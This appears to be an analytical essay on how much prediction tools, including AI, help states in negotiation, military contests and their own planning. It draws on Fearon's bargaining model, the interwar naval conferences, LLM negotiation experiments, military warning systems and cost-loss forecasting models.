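| Nothing | 37.5% | 0.656 | 0.278 |
| Whether it is above 0.15 | 6.25% | 0.695 | 0.298 |
| Whether it is above 0.2 | 12.5% | 0.706 | 0.278 |
| Which quarter of the range it is in | 0% | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| The exact figure | 0% | 0.800 | 0.200 |

With the tool that reveals only whether B's cost is above 0.2, A demands 0.80 if it is, and B always accepts. If it isn't, A demands 0.65 and B refuses a quarter of the time. B's average payoff is the same as when A had no tool, because two opposite changes cancel out. When B's cost is below 0.2, its average payoff rises from 0.306 to 0.356, because A pushes it into fewer wars. When B's cost is above 0.2, its payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.20, because A knows it can safely demand more.

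If the tool draws the line at 0.15 instead, B is better off than if A had no tool. A learns when B is likely to fight and cuts its demand to 0.625 in those cases, but it doesn't learn enough to ask for more than 0.75 in the others. A would still prefer the tool that draws the line at 0.2, because A gets slightly more with it, even though the risk of war is twice as high.

Once the tool can place B's cost in the right quarter of the range, A always makes a demand that B will accept. Further accuracy only moves part of the prize from B to A. Counting the wars each tool prevents would therefore show no difference between the last two, even though B's share is a fifth smaller with the more accurate one.

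The pattern also depends on A's cost of war. If that cost were 0.4 instead of 0.1, then without a tool A would play safe and demand only 0.6. A perfect tool would have no wars to prevent and would just halve B's average payoff from 0.4 to 0.2.

In this example A is uncertain only about how much B would suffer from a war. Governments also misjudge who would win. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain before the 1904 war with Japan that they could win it. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. Russia refused to make serious concessions over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan attacked. An accurate forecast would have given the Tsar a reason to demand less, which might have prevented the war.

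### Who makes the final offer

A has a large advantage in this example because it makes a single demand that B can only accept or reject. Fearon describes the demand as a fait accompli, in which A seizes some territory and B has to decide whether to fight for it.

Suppose instead that B makes the only offer and knows A's costs. War is worth 0.5 to A, so B offers 0.5 and A accepts. A gets 0.5 whether it has a perfect tool or none, because it cannot use what it knows about B. When A makes the only demand, it averages 0.656 without a tool. Making the demand is therefore worth 0.156 to A, slightly more than the 0.144 it gains from a perfect tool in that case.

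In most real negotiations, either side can make another offer, so neither has this advantage completely. A state comes closer to having it when it can act first or walk away more easily than the other side. This suggests a prediction tool is most valuable to a state that can already set the terms. A small country might predict exactly how much a great power would concede on tariffs but still have no way to make it concede that much.

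B could also bind itself publicly to a minimum share, which would change what A can usefully demand even if A knows B's costs.

### The Washington Naval Conference

In November 1921 the main naval powers met in Washington to limit their fleets. Without a deal, they faced an expensive shipbuilding race. The U.S. State Department and Army jointly funded a codebreaking bureau, later known as the Black Chamber, under Herbert Yardley. According to a U.S. Army account, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. Shortly before the conference, it broke Japan's diplomatic code and began to read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates.

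Much of the bargaining with Japan was about the ratio of battleships and aircraft carriers. Japan wanted 3.5 for every 5 that the United States and Britain each had. The telegrams revealed the lowest ratio it would accept. Japan eventually agreed to 3. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, gives the final ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy.

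The Americans could read the other side's limit and didn't have to forecast it, so the case gives a rough idea of how much even an excellent forecast might achieve.

An essay in the series *United States Cryptologic History* credits the codebreakers with helping American negotiators push Japan's ratio down from 3.5 to 3. Naval officers on both sides thought this difference might decide whether Japan could hold off the American fleet in a war. But the negotiators might have got the same ratio without the decoded telegrams, because the United States and Britain both demanded it and had strong bargaining positions. The New York Times had even guessed how far Japan would go, and a secret forecast adds little when a newspaper has already published a good guess.

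The American delegation had other sources too. Munson, a US naval officer, writes that American intelligence collectors in Tokyo telegraphed the negotiators more than a thousand pages of reports a month. The ambassador added a daily summary of the Japanese press.

The telegrams also had little to do with how the conference began. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes used the first session to propose that the powers stop building large warships, scrap ships he named, and limit their fleets to a fixed ratio. He had kept the plan secret, so Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, had to work out his country's policy while waiting to reply. Hughes gained this advantage by surprising the other delegations, without needing to predict their limits.

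Knowing Japan's limit did not help the Americans against Britain, whose codes Yardley's bureau could rarely read. The British outmanoeuvred the Americans on the details.

Japan also may not have lost much. It was the weakest of the three largest naval powers and would have fallen much further behind in a building race. It scrapped far fewer ships than the United States or Britain. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that the head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a limit on both fleets could favour Japan because it would make the American fleet less of a threat.

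In Fearon's model, a state that gets only its reservation point gains nothing from the deal. Japan accepted the lowest ratio in its instructions and still did much better than it would have done in a building race. This suggests that the instructions in the telegrams didn't reveal Japan's true reservation point. Tokyo might have accepted less if the talks had been about to collapse. A prediction tool that learned from a government's instructions or past concessions could also overestimate the least that government would accept.

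The ratio also limited how much each country could build but did not require any country to build that much. Britain and Japan built up to their limits in the restricted classes of warship and added many other vessels, especially cruisers. The United States was unwilling to spend the money, and the real ratio fell to almost 5:4:3.

A second conference, at Geneva in 1927, failed even though British codebreakers could read the main American and Japanese codes. The British could use this intelligence to see how far apart the British and American positions were, but not to close the gap. Britain offered to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to all warships, but at a total tonnage that no American government would pay for. The United States wanted Britain to cut its fleet to the size that Congress would fund for the American fleet.

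### More issues and more parties

When two states bargain over a single issue, a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other, although both can gain by avoiding conflict. When they bargain over several issues, a forecasting tool can also help them find trades that benefit both. Suppose A values fishing rights at 8 and a border crossing at 2, while B values the fishing rights at 2 and the crossing at 8. If they share both equally, each gets 5. If A takes the fishing rights and B takes the crossing, each gets 8. A might propose this trade if a tool predicted B's priorities, and B would gain as well.

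States can sometimes settle an otherwise difficult dispute by bringing in another issue or offering money. Fearon notes that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. *AI prediction services and risks of war* suggests that AI could propose such payments and links between issues. But if A knows how badly B wants the border crossing, it can also pretend to want the crossing and demand something from B in return for giving it up.

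A state's limit is harder to predict when more parties are negotiating, because each side's limit depends on what the others do. At a third naval conference, in London in 1930, the Americans wanted to build 21 heavy cruisers. The British expected that if the United States insisted on more than 18, Japan would demand more than 12, and Britain would then need more as well. Japan also had to consider that Britain and the United States might sign a treaty without it. Forecasting Japan's limit would therefore have required forecasting British and American decisions too.

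Britain had unusually good information at this conference. According to *United States Cryptologic History*, its codebreakers seem to have read the messages of the American, French, Italian and Japanese delegations. The chief British negotiator, Robert Craigie, knew from these messages and other sources that the Japanese and American governments both wanted a deal. He could also read the Japanese delegates' reports of their conversations with him.

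Japan wanted 70% of American strength in heavy cruisers, while the Americans wanted to hold it to 60%. Craigie thought of a compromise and secretly suggested it to the Japanese. The United States would have the right to 18 heavy cruisers but would not start building three of them until the end of the treaty period. Japan would get close to the ratio it wanted for as long as the treaty lasted, and the Americans would not have to concede it formally. According to the essay, Craigie might have managed this without the codebreakers, because the solution was obvious, but it would have been much harder.

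The intercepted messages also made Britain more willing to compromise. Japan's diplomats and admirals disagreed so sharply that they hid telegrams from each other, and for several weeks the British understood both groups' strategies better than either group did. The diplomats were open about the split, which strengthened their position because they could point out that the admirals might reject a worse deal. The messages confirmed the split. Fearon's model assumes that each state has a single reservation point, but in 1930 the Japanese navy and foreign ministry had very different ones.

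Some of the intelligence was hard to use as leverage. The messages showed that Tokyo was very worried about its finances, but British and American officials raised the subject only carefully and indirectly. Japan was preparing to join the gold standard, and the British and American treasuries wanted it to succeed. An open threat would also have angered the Japanese government.

The Americans had closed Yardley's bureau several months earlier, but this seems to have done them little harm. When the talks reached a crisis, the British gave the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, their conclusions from codebreaking without revealing the source. A state without a prediction tool can get some of the benefit from a friendly state that has one.

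### Experiments with AI negotiators

Historians can't easily tell how much a forecast helped a negotiator, because they can't rerun a conference without the intelligence that codebreakers supplied. Researchers can rerun negotiations with AI models. They give each model private instructions, then compare the deals it makes when they change its opponent or its information.

The most realistic of these experiments is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the AI company had its Claude models buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The models then negotiated without human help.

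Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every employee had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users in the mixed runs. Telling a model to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

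The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. If something similar happened in diplomacy, a state without a forecasting tool might not realise that it had a reason to buy one or protect itself against other states' tools. But the employees were bargaining over small sums, and a trade ministry would probably examine a treaty more closely.

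*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports larger gaps in supply-chain negotiations between GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, in which every model played both buyer and seller against each of the others. A model's share of the gains from trade depended on its opponent. As a seller, Qwen kept 33.6% against GPT-5.2 but only 21.0% against Gemini. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 got only 37.9% against another copy of itself but about 66% against Qwen.

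Whether a model was buying or selling also mattered. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger versions of one Qwen model generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers, but the choice of model for the seller affected the result much more than the choice for the buyer. All 13 models in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) had an advantage as the seller, though they closed slightly fewer deals in that role. In Fearon's model, too, A's payoff depends heavily on whether it makes the demand or receives it.

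Stronger models often bargain better in these experiments, but better prediction may not be the reason, since they may also be more persuasive, more patient or better at arithmetic. To measure how much prediction helps, researchers need to keep the model the same and change only the information it has about the other side.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) at the software company Salesforce had two copies of a model negotiate the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including the price, delivery time, colour and warranty, and the researchers randomly chose how much each side cared about each term. They gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations under each condition.

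Knowing the other side's priorities did not reliably help the informed side. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the seller did worse than when neither side was informed, and the buyer did better. Scores ran from 0 for a side's walk-away point to 1 for its ideal deal. The two sides' combined score rose only from 1.096 when neither was informed to 1.148 when both were.

The models' written reasoning showed that they often identified the other side's priorities early and correctly, but they tended to give the other side what it wanted without getting enough in return. For example, an informed seller might improve the warranty because the buyer wanted a better one, without asking for a higher price. The final deals depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on what the two sides valued. The researchers tried requiring the models to name something to ask for whenever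 they gave something up, but this didn't make the final deals more efficient.

This is the closest available test of whether forecasting the other side's position leads to a better deal, and it found no reliable advantage. However, it covered only two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025. The lists also showed what the other side cared about most, but not its reservation point. A reservation point, such as the highest price a buyer would pay, might have been easier to use.

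Some models also fail to use a bargaining advantage that researchers give them. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models negotiate over a house. In one version, the buyer had young children, a spouse who wanted to move as soon as possible, and no other house to consider. A seller should be able to get a high price from such a buyer. But GPT-4o-mini consistently settled near the buyer's target price of $225,000, whichever side had the stronger position.

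Most of these negotiations had only two sides. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested several kinds of negotiating software in a market where they competed for a limited number of buyers. One program had been trained only in separate two-party talks, and it found a match in a far smaller share of negotiations once it had rivals. Another version, trained against rivals, avoided this problem but failed because the market data differed from its training data. A tool that a state developed for bilateral trade talks could have similar trouble at a conference like the one in London.

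These results may not hold for states. Unlike a model selling a bicycle, a state can threaten the other side and may need its parliament to approve a deal. The models in these experiments also had no later negotiations to consider, whereas governments negotiate with each other repeatedly, so a state that takes everything it can this year may find its partner less cooperative next year.

The Salesforce result may also have little bearing on a state that gives its forecasts to human diplomats. Experienced negotiators know to ask for something in return for a concession, which the models repeatedly failed to do. Craigie knew what the Japanese and Americans wanted in 1930, and he also understood cruisers well enough to design a deal around those aims.

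## Predicting an opponent's moves in a military contest

Forecasts could be easier to turn into an advantage in war than in diplomacy, because a general who knows where an attack will come can act without the agreement that a negotiator needs even after learning the other side's limit. But an opponent at war also has more reason to hide its plans or choose them at random.

Suppose a country has one reserve brigade, which needs three days to reach any part of the border. The brigade will arrive in time only if the country has at least three days' warning of an invasion. The country also needs to know where the attack will come, because the brigade can defend only one sector. A country with enough troops to hold the whole border would gain much less from a forecast. The attacker can also use forecasts to achieve surprise, by predicting which sector the defender will leave weak.

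### Guarding one of two routes

Suppose an attacker can take a northern or a southern route, and the defender can guard only one of them. An attack on an unguarded route is worth 10 to the attacker in the north and 6 in the south. An attack on a guarded route fails and is worth 0. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, and they play this contest many times.

If the attacker always goes north, a defender who notices will always guard the north, and the attacker will get nothing. The attacker can avoid this with a mixed strategy. Let *p* be the probability that it goes north. If the defender guards the north, the attacker succeeds only when it goes south, so it averages 6(1 − *p*). If the defender guards the south, the attacker averages 10*p*. The attacker does best to make the two equal:

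6(1 − *p*) = 10*p*

This gives *p* = 6/16, or 37.5%, and the attacker averages 3.75 whichever route the defender guards. A tool with data on every previous attack could calculate the 37.5% exactly, but the defender still couldn't tell from it which route the attacker will take today, so the attacker's average wouldn't fall.

The defender can also randomise. If it guards the north 62.5% of the time, it holds the attacker to an average of 3.75 without forecasting anything. The table compares this defender with one whose tool has detected how often the attacker goes north.

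| How often the attacker goes north | Attacker's average if the defender randomises | Attacker's average if the defender's tool detects the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3.75 | 0 |
| 70% | 3.75 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 3 |
| 37.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The tool saves the defender an average of 1.95 per attack if the attacker goes north 70% of the time, but nothing if the attacker randomises correctly. Even rough randomising protects the attacker well. An attacker that chooses by coin toss still averages 3 per attack, which is 80% of the most it can guarantee.

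The attacker may also have a forecasting tool. If the defender guards the north 80% of the time, an attacker that detects this can always go south and average 4.8. A defender that always guards the route its tool rates as more likely could become predictable in the same way.

A forecasting tool also needs a record of past moves to learn from. Suppose seven of the first ten attacks go north. An attacker choosing at random, with a 37.5% chance of going north each time, would go north at least that often only about 4% of the time, so the defender has good reason to suspect a habit. Some kinds of fighting produce ten attacks very quickly. *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reports that Ukrainian and Russian troops launch thousands of drones at each other every day. But a country may invade its neighbour only once in fifty years, which leaves no series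 of past invasions to search for a pattern.

### What randomising cannot hide

A random choice stays secret only until the attacker starts to carry it out. For example, once trucks begin moving fuel north, the defender can look for them without needing to know the attacker's habits.

Suppose the defender in the example gets a warning before each attack that names the right route 75% of the time, whichever route the attacker has chosen. The attacker's best response is to go north more often, about 64% of the time, so that the defender can't safely trust a warning of a southern attack. Even so, the attacker can now guarantee only 2.14 on average. For a warning with accuracy *a* of at least 50%, the attacker can guarantee

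60(1 − *a*) / (10 − 4*a*)

which falls to 0.94 when the warning is 90% accurate and to 0 when it is perfect. Randomising therefore protects an attacker well against a tool that studies its past and much less well against one that can read its preparations.

Preparations for a large air attack can reveal it in advance. Statement's *Ukraine Can Detect Russian Mass Attacks Days in Advance* (2026), which relays reporting by Le Monde, says Ukraine had six days' warning of Russia's attack on 14 May 2026. For its largest attacks, Russia has to coordinate bombers, warships in two seas, missile crews and hundreds of drone operators. According to the Ukrainian air force, moving planes and ships and arming missiles often gives the attack away. This is mainly detection, and the report doesn't credit an AI forecast. Ukraine might still detect these preparations even if Russia chose its attack dates at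 random.

This example complicates a suggestion in *AI prediction services and risks of war* that small powers may be less able to randomise their moves, which would make it easier for a great power with a prediction tool to attack them. The essay gives no reason, but a plausible one is that small powers have fewer forces, bases and routes to choose from.

In the route example, an attacker with only one route gets nothing, because the defender always guards it. A second route raises the attacker's guaranteed average to 3.75. A third route would raise it to 4.62 if that route were worth 6, but only to 3.87 if it were worth 4. A small state with a single usable port would therefore be in serious trouble, while a state with two or three good options would have much of the protection that randomising can give.

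A great power's size can also make it easier to predict. It has more bombers to choose from, but a big operation involves more people and machines, some of which will be visible. A small state that hides a few missile launchers on trucks may leave fewer signs. It also doesn't need advanced technology to choose routes at random, although its commanders would have to accept sometimes taking the worse one. The suggestion is most convincing for small states that depend on a few fixed sites. The essay offers no evidence on how well states of different sizes randomise.

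### American warning systems

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, April 2025) concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Some experts interviewed for the paper doubted that AI would ever identify the moment a conflict would break out. AI has since caught up with strong human forecasters in public contests, but those contests include few questions about surprise attacks.

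Balakrishnan and her co-authors describe three kinds of model. The first gives each country a score for political instability, and its developers claim to forecast up to two years ahead. The second forecasts the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, over weeks or months. The third predicts where something will happen, such as where troops will move next, usually no more than a week ahead. Governments and companies have used this third kind on narrow areas such as Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait.

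A defender with one reserve brigade would most want a location model, but that model would leave the least time to move the brigade. An instability score would leave plenty of time but give no indication of where to send it.

As evidence of AI's advantages, the same report cites Raven Sentry, a US military system that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and the company Rhombus Power, which reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its single sentence on them gives no figures for how often either system raised a false alarm or missed an attack. Without those figures, readers can't judge whether the systems were accurate or just issued warnings constantly. Taliban attacks were probably easier to predict than the invasion, because there were many earlier attacks to learn from.

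The US military's Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) began under NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and U.S. Northern Command, which defends the American homeland. The first, in December 2020, was a tabletop exercise that tried out AI alerts about the movements of a major military rival.

NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *U.S. Northern Command executes the second in a series* (2021) describes the next experiment, on 22 and 23 March 2021. Leaders from all 11 US combatant commands, which run military operations around the world, tested three AI decision aids called Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia. The scenario was a global confrontation with two rivals of nearly equal strength, and the organisers linked it to a live flying exercise.

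The third experiment ran from 8 to 15 July 2021 and had three stages, according to NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment*. Participants looked for earlier signs of an attack, planned how to move supplies while an opponent interfered, and used a program called Matchmaker to find ways to deter or defend against the threat with the forces available. Only the search for early signs had much to do with forecasting.

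General Glen VanHerck, who led both commands, explained how the alerts worked in *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021). Software learned how many cars were usually parked at a site connected to a rival. If the number changed by more than a set amount, it raised an alert, and staff could point a satellite at the site. VanHerck said this could warn commanders days in advance. Data had often reached them late, so they had to react to a rival's move. With an early warning, they could position forces, prepare public messages or telephone the other side.

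In the car park example, the software detects a change, and people then have to forecast what it means. A car park might fill up because of an invasion, a training exercise or a social event. TWZ's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared the idea to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, but the car park example is more modest than that.

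VanHerck doubted that the experiment used any new technology. The satellites and radars were already collecting the data, but much of it went unused. He said that the old methods left about 98% of the data from the radars watching North America's northern approaches unanalysed, and that new software could assess all of it. A military could gain several days this way without getting better at forecasting.

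His claim about days also concerns only how early the alerts came. Judging their accuracy would require knowing how often hostile moves followed alerts and how often they came without one. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) notes that much of the experiment is classified, so outsiders have little beyond the general's account.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office took over the series in 2022 and has generally run an experiment about every 90 days. DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom* (2025) describes the thirteenth, which ended in spring 2025. Its main reported success was a network for sharing data where communications are poor. Participants also connected several generative AI tools to existing military work, but a defence official did not answer questions about who made the tools or what they did.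 The available results concern moving and processing information and don't include a forecast of an opponent's move.

By 2026 the most prominent American military AI system was Maven Smart System, which helps forces find targets and organise strikes rather than predict an opponent's moves. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury, during which Iran retaliated with drones and missiles. Stanley runs the Pentagon's AI office, so he has an interest in presenting its work as a success. Even if the figure is right, it reflects how quickly people and machines can do that work and isn't evidence that Maven can predict what Iran will do next.

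Another project in Stanley's statement, Ender's Foundry, is closer to forecasting. It is a simulation in which the military can develop new tactics, using data from live exercises. How useful its lessons are will depend partly on how well the simulated enemy resembles the real one.

Stanley gives an expert estimate that the Chinese state has invested $150–300bn in recent decades in the energy and computing infrastructure that AI needs. This investment shows that China can run large AI systems, but not whether its military has a tool that forecasts American moves, or how accurate such a tool would be.

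*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a more direct way to forecast an enemy's plan. The system would first extract roads, rivers and mountains from digital maps. A model trained on the enemy's military doctrine would then combine this terrain with current reports of enemy units' locations and sizes. The system would use this to draft several plans the enemy might follow, rank them and select the most likely.

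This is a design, not a tested product. It also depends on the enemy following its doctrine, and a clever opponent can depart from it. Choosing only the most likely plan also loses useful information. In the route example, an attacker that randomises correctly goes south 62.5% of the time, so a system would select "south". A defender that always acted on this would leave the more valuable northern route open, and an attacker that noticed could take it every time.

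### Forecasting in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry set up an AI centre called A1 in March 2026 with British government support. Euromaidan Press' *What is inside Ukraine's new defense AI hub* (2026) reported that the centre would use battlefield data to predict Russian moves. Its head, Danylo Tsvok, told Hunder that the war could become a "war of operating systems" within three to five years, and that the side that had more data and understood it better would have the advantage.

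One of the centre's projects is SPECTR, which several combat units are testing. According to UNN's *It will predict the enemy's actions*, it analyses combat data for patterns and recommends plans. Tsvok says it will help troops predict the enemy's possible moves, but this is a developer's hope for a system still in trials. SPECTR's other tasks, such as automating routine work at headquarters, could be useful even if its predictions were poor.

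A narrower tool may be closer to use. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks* (Vivdych, October 2026) reported that a model developed by Ukraine and NATO was ready to be integrated into the army's systems. The model uses past attacks and the weather to forecast which types of drone Russia will use, where, and at what hours. The developers tested it on real data. A second tool, which ranks artillery plans, was still in trials.

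24 Канал's *Украина будет использовать ИИ для прогнозирования ударов российских дронов* distinguishes this model from Vezha, an AI module that Ukraine already uses. Vezha finds and labels Russian equipment in satellite images, drone video and radio signals, while the new model is supposed to forecast attacks. Journalists expect the army to add it to DELTA, the battle management system that contains Vezha, but the ministry has not confirmed this.

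Drone attacks are much better suited to forecasting than invasions are. They happen so often that a model can learn quickly and its developers can soon find out whether it works. The weather also limits what an attacker can do. If high winds ground Russia's small drones, for example, Russia can't regain surprise by randomising its launch times. A useful forecast would let Ukraine send its limited air defences to the area under threat for the few hours they are needed.

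The developers' test would be most informative if they compared the model with a simple rule, such as expecting drones today wherever they came yesterday. The model may also be less accurate in use than on old data, because the Russians could change their habits once they noticed defenders waiting for them, or attack in a pattern meant to mislead.

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (June 2026) publicised an AI model that the command had developed to support Ukraine. It presented the model partly as a signal to Russian forces that others could monitor and understand them from far away. The signal might discourage some attacks, but it also gives Russian commanders a reason to become less predictable, which would make any tool that relies on their habits less useful.

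### Finding nuclear forces

The largest military advantage proposed for prediction is locating an opponent's nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. Many states therefore keep some missiles on submarines or on trucks that move around. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could make it much easier to work out where these weapons are. A state that knew their locations could consider destroying them in a first strike, with a much lower risk of retaliation.

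Targeting mobile missiles would mostly depend on detection, but forecasting could fill an important gap. A satellite might photograph a missile truck that then drives away before an attacker's missile arrives. A tool that had learned which roads and hiding places the crews preferred might be able to estimate where the truck was going.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses how the ability to predict an opponent's moves could threaten mobile missiles, and reports that some analysts also expect networks of drones in the air, on the sea and underwater to threaten submarines. This would be difficult because the attacker would have to find and track every one of a country's mobile nuclear weapons, as even one that survived might destroy a city.

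Suppose a country has 20 missile trucks and an attacker has a 95% chance of locating each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 36% chance of locating all 20. If its chance of locating each truck is 99%, its chance of locating all 20 rises to 82%, which still leaves almost a one in five chance that it misses at least one. But the errors might not be independent. A hiding method that worked against the tool once might work many times, so an attacker that expected to miss one truck could miss ten.

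*AI prediction services and risks of war* gives two reasons to doubt that predicting an opponent's moves will have much influence. One is that a state can't easily check the accuracy of its predictions without risking a nuclear war. This objection is not quite decisive, because a state could predict where a truck will be tomorrow and then photograph the place to check. But such tests can include only trucks that the state eventually finds, so if it never finds some of them, the tool will look more accurate than it is. Crews may also behave differently in a crisis, when the state would most want to rely on its peacetime results.

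The essay's other reason is that the threatened state could build new weapons. If the country in the illustration doubled its trucks to 40, an attacker with a 99% chance of locating each truck would have a 67% chance of locating them all, down from 82%. At 95% per truck, the chance of locating them all would fall from 36% to 13%. But building trucks and missiles takes time and money, so a poor country with a small arsenal might be vulnerable for years.

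Moving the existing trucks less predictably would be quicker. The attacker in the route example lost something by randomising, because it often had to take the less valuable route. A missile crew usually has no such problem. If a hundred forest roads hide a truck equally well, the crew can choose one at random and lose almost nothing. But the truck still needs fuel, guards and a way to receive orders, and these could reveal where it has gone.

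A state may feel threatened even if its rival's tool is not good enough to support a first strike, because the tool is at least as hard for the state to assess as it is for the rival. *Against racing to AGI* warns that nuclear powers would have to assume their weapons were at greater risk and might put their forces on higher alert and react to more ambiguous signs of an attack.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a possible response, automating retaliation so that it would happen even if a first strike destroyed the state's command system. The paper gives Dead Hand as an example and notes that very few scholars support automating the use of nuclear weapons. It also reports the more reassuring possibility that AI could make early warning of a nuclear attack more accurate. A state with better warning would be more likely to tell a real attack from a false alarm and, if it had enough time,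 to disperse its trucks before the missiles arrived.

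## Forecasts as a guide to a state's own decisions

A government that expects a drought can fill its grain stores even if it knows nothing about its rivals' plans. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of research on forecasting methods, points out that every policy is a claim about the future. But it warns that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily lead to better policies.

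### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have a simple model of what a forecast is worth to someone who has to act on it. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to the early twentieth century. Suppose a government can protect a port from storm damage at a cost C. If it does nothing and a storm comes, it loses L. When the probability of a storm is *q*, doing nothing costs *q*L on average, while protecting the port costs C whatever happens. The government should therefore protect the port if

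*q* > C/L

If the cost of preparing (C) is a tenth of the loss it would prevent (L), the government should act whenever the probability of a storm is above 10%, so it will often be right to prepare for storms that don't come. Low ratios of C to L are common. Richardson cites 0.125 for gritting roads in winter and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners.

Suppose that protecting the port for a month costs 1, a storm costs 10 if the port is unprotected, and storms come in 5% of months. Without a forecast, the government does better to leave the port unprotected, which costs an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 a month, than to pay 1 every month for protection. With a perfect forecast, it would pay for protection only in the 5% of months with a storm, at an average cost of 0.05 a month.

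A more realistic tool might give warning of 80% of storms but also raise a false alarm in 10% of quiet months. The average cost is then

(0.05 × 0.8 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.1 × 1) + (0.05 × 0.2 × 10) = 0.235

The three terms are the costs of preparing for real storms, preparing for false alarms and missing storms.

| Forecast | Average monthly cost | Share of a perfect forecast's saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0% |
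| Catches 80% of storms, false alarms in 30% of quiet months | 0.425 | 17% |
| Catches 80% of storms, false alarms in 10% of quiet months | 0.235 | 59% |
| Perfect | 0.05 | 100% |

Raising the false alarm rate from 10% to 30% of quiet months removes more than two-thirds of the tool's value, and at 38% the tool would be worthless. Lowering the rate from 30% back to 10% saves 0.19 a month. Catching every storm instead of 80% of them would save only 0.09, because there are 19 quiet months for every month with a storm.

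Even the better tool's warnings are usually wrong. Over 1,000 months, it would give 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones. The government should still act on all of them, because a storm follows about 30% of warnings and protection is worth its cost whenever the chance of a storm is above 10%. Roulston and Smith make a similar point in *The boy who cried wolf*. The villagers in the fable apparently would not tolerate a false alarm rate of about 67%, but they might have tolerated a higher one if they had compared the cost of responding with the value of their sheep.

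### Rare events and different users

The better tool would do harm if storms were rarer. If they came in 1% of months, leaving the port unprotected would cost 0.10 a month, while following the tool's warnings would cost 0.127. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the general condition. Following warnings is cheaper than never acting only if

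hit rate / false alarm rate > [C/(L − C)] × [(1 − *s*)/*s*]

where *s* is how often the event happens. In the example, the right-hand side is about 2 when storms come in 5% of months and 11 when they come in 1%. The better tool's ratio is 8. Wars and coups are also rare, so a warning system for them needs a very low false alarm rate unless preparing is cheap compared with the damage.

A government might still accept more false alarms than this suggests if it cared more about avoiding ruin than about its average costs. In Stephenson's example of a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty, a forecaster should accept false alarms on about 8% of quiet days to minimise the average loss, but on 23% to minimise losses in an unusually bad month.

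The same forecast can also be worth a lot to one state and nothing to another. Suppose a second government gets the better tool but has to pay 3 to protect its port, perhaps because it has to hire equipment from abroad. Protection is then worth buying only if the chance of a storm is above 30%, and the chance after a warning is just below that, so the tool saves this government nothing. Richardson found similar differences with real five-day rain forecasts. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. A power gap could therefore remain even after every state had the same tool, if some states could respond more cheaply than others.

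A tool that gives probabilities is useful to more states than one that only says yes or no, because each state can decide how high the probability must be before it acts. In Richardson's data, every kind of user gained more from probabilities than from yes-or-no forecasts.

Overall accuracy scores can hide this value. The Brier skill score measures how much a forecaster's Brier score improves on the score from always forecasting the historical average. Richardson shows that this skill score equals the forecasts' average value to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly across the full range. For one set of heavy rain forecasts, the skill score was only 0.06 out of 1, yet the users best placed to benefit got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. Similarly, a tool that barely beats historical averages in a forecasting contest could still be valuable to a state that can prepare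 cheaply for a rare disaster.

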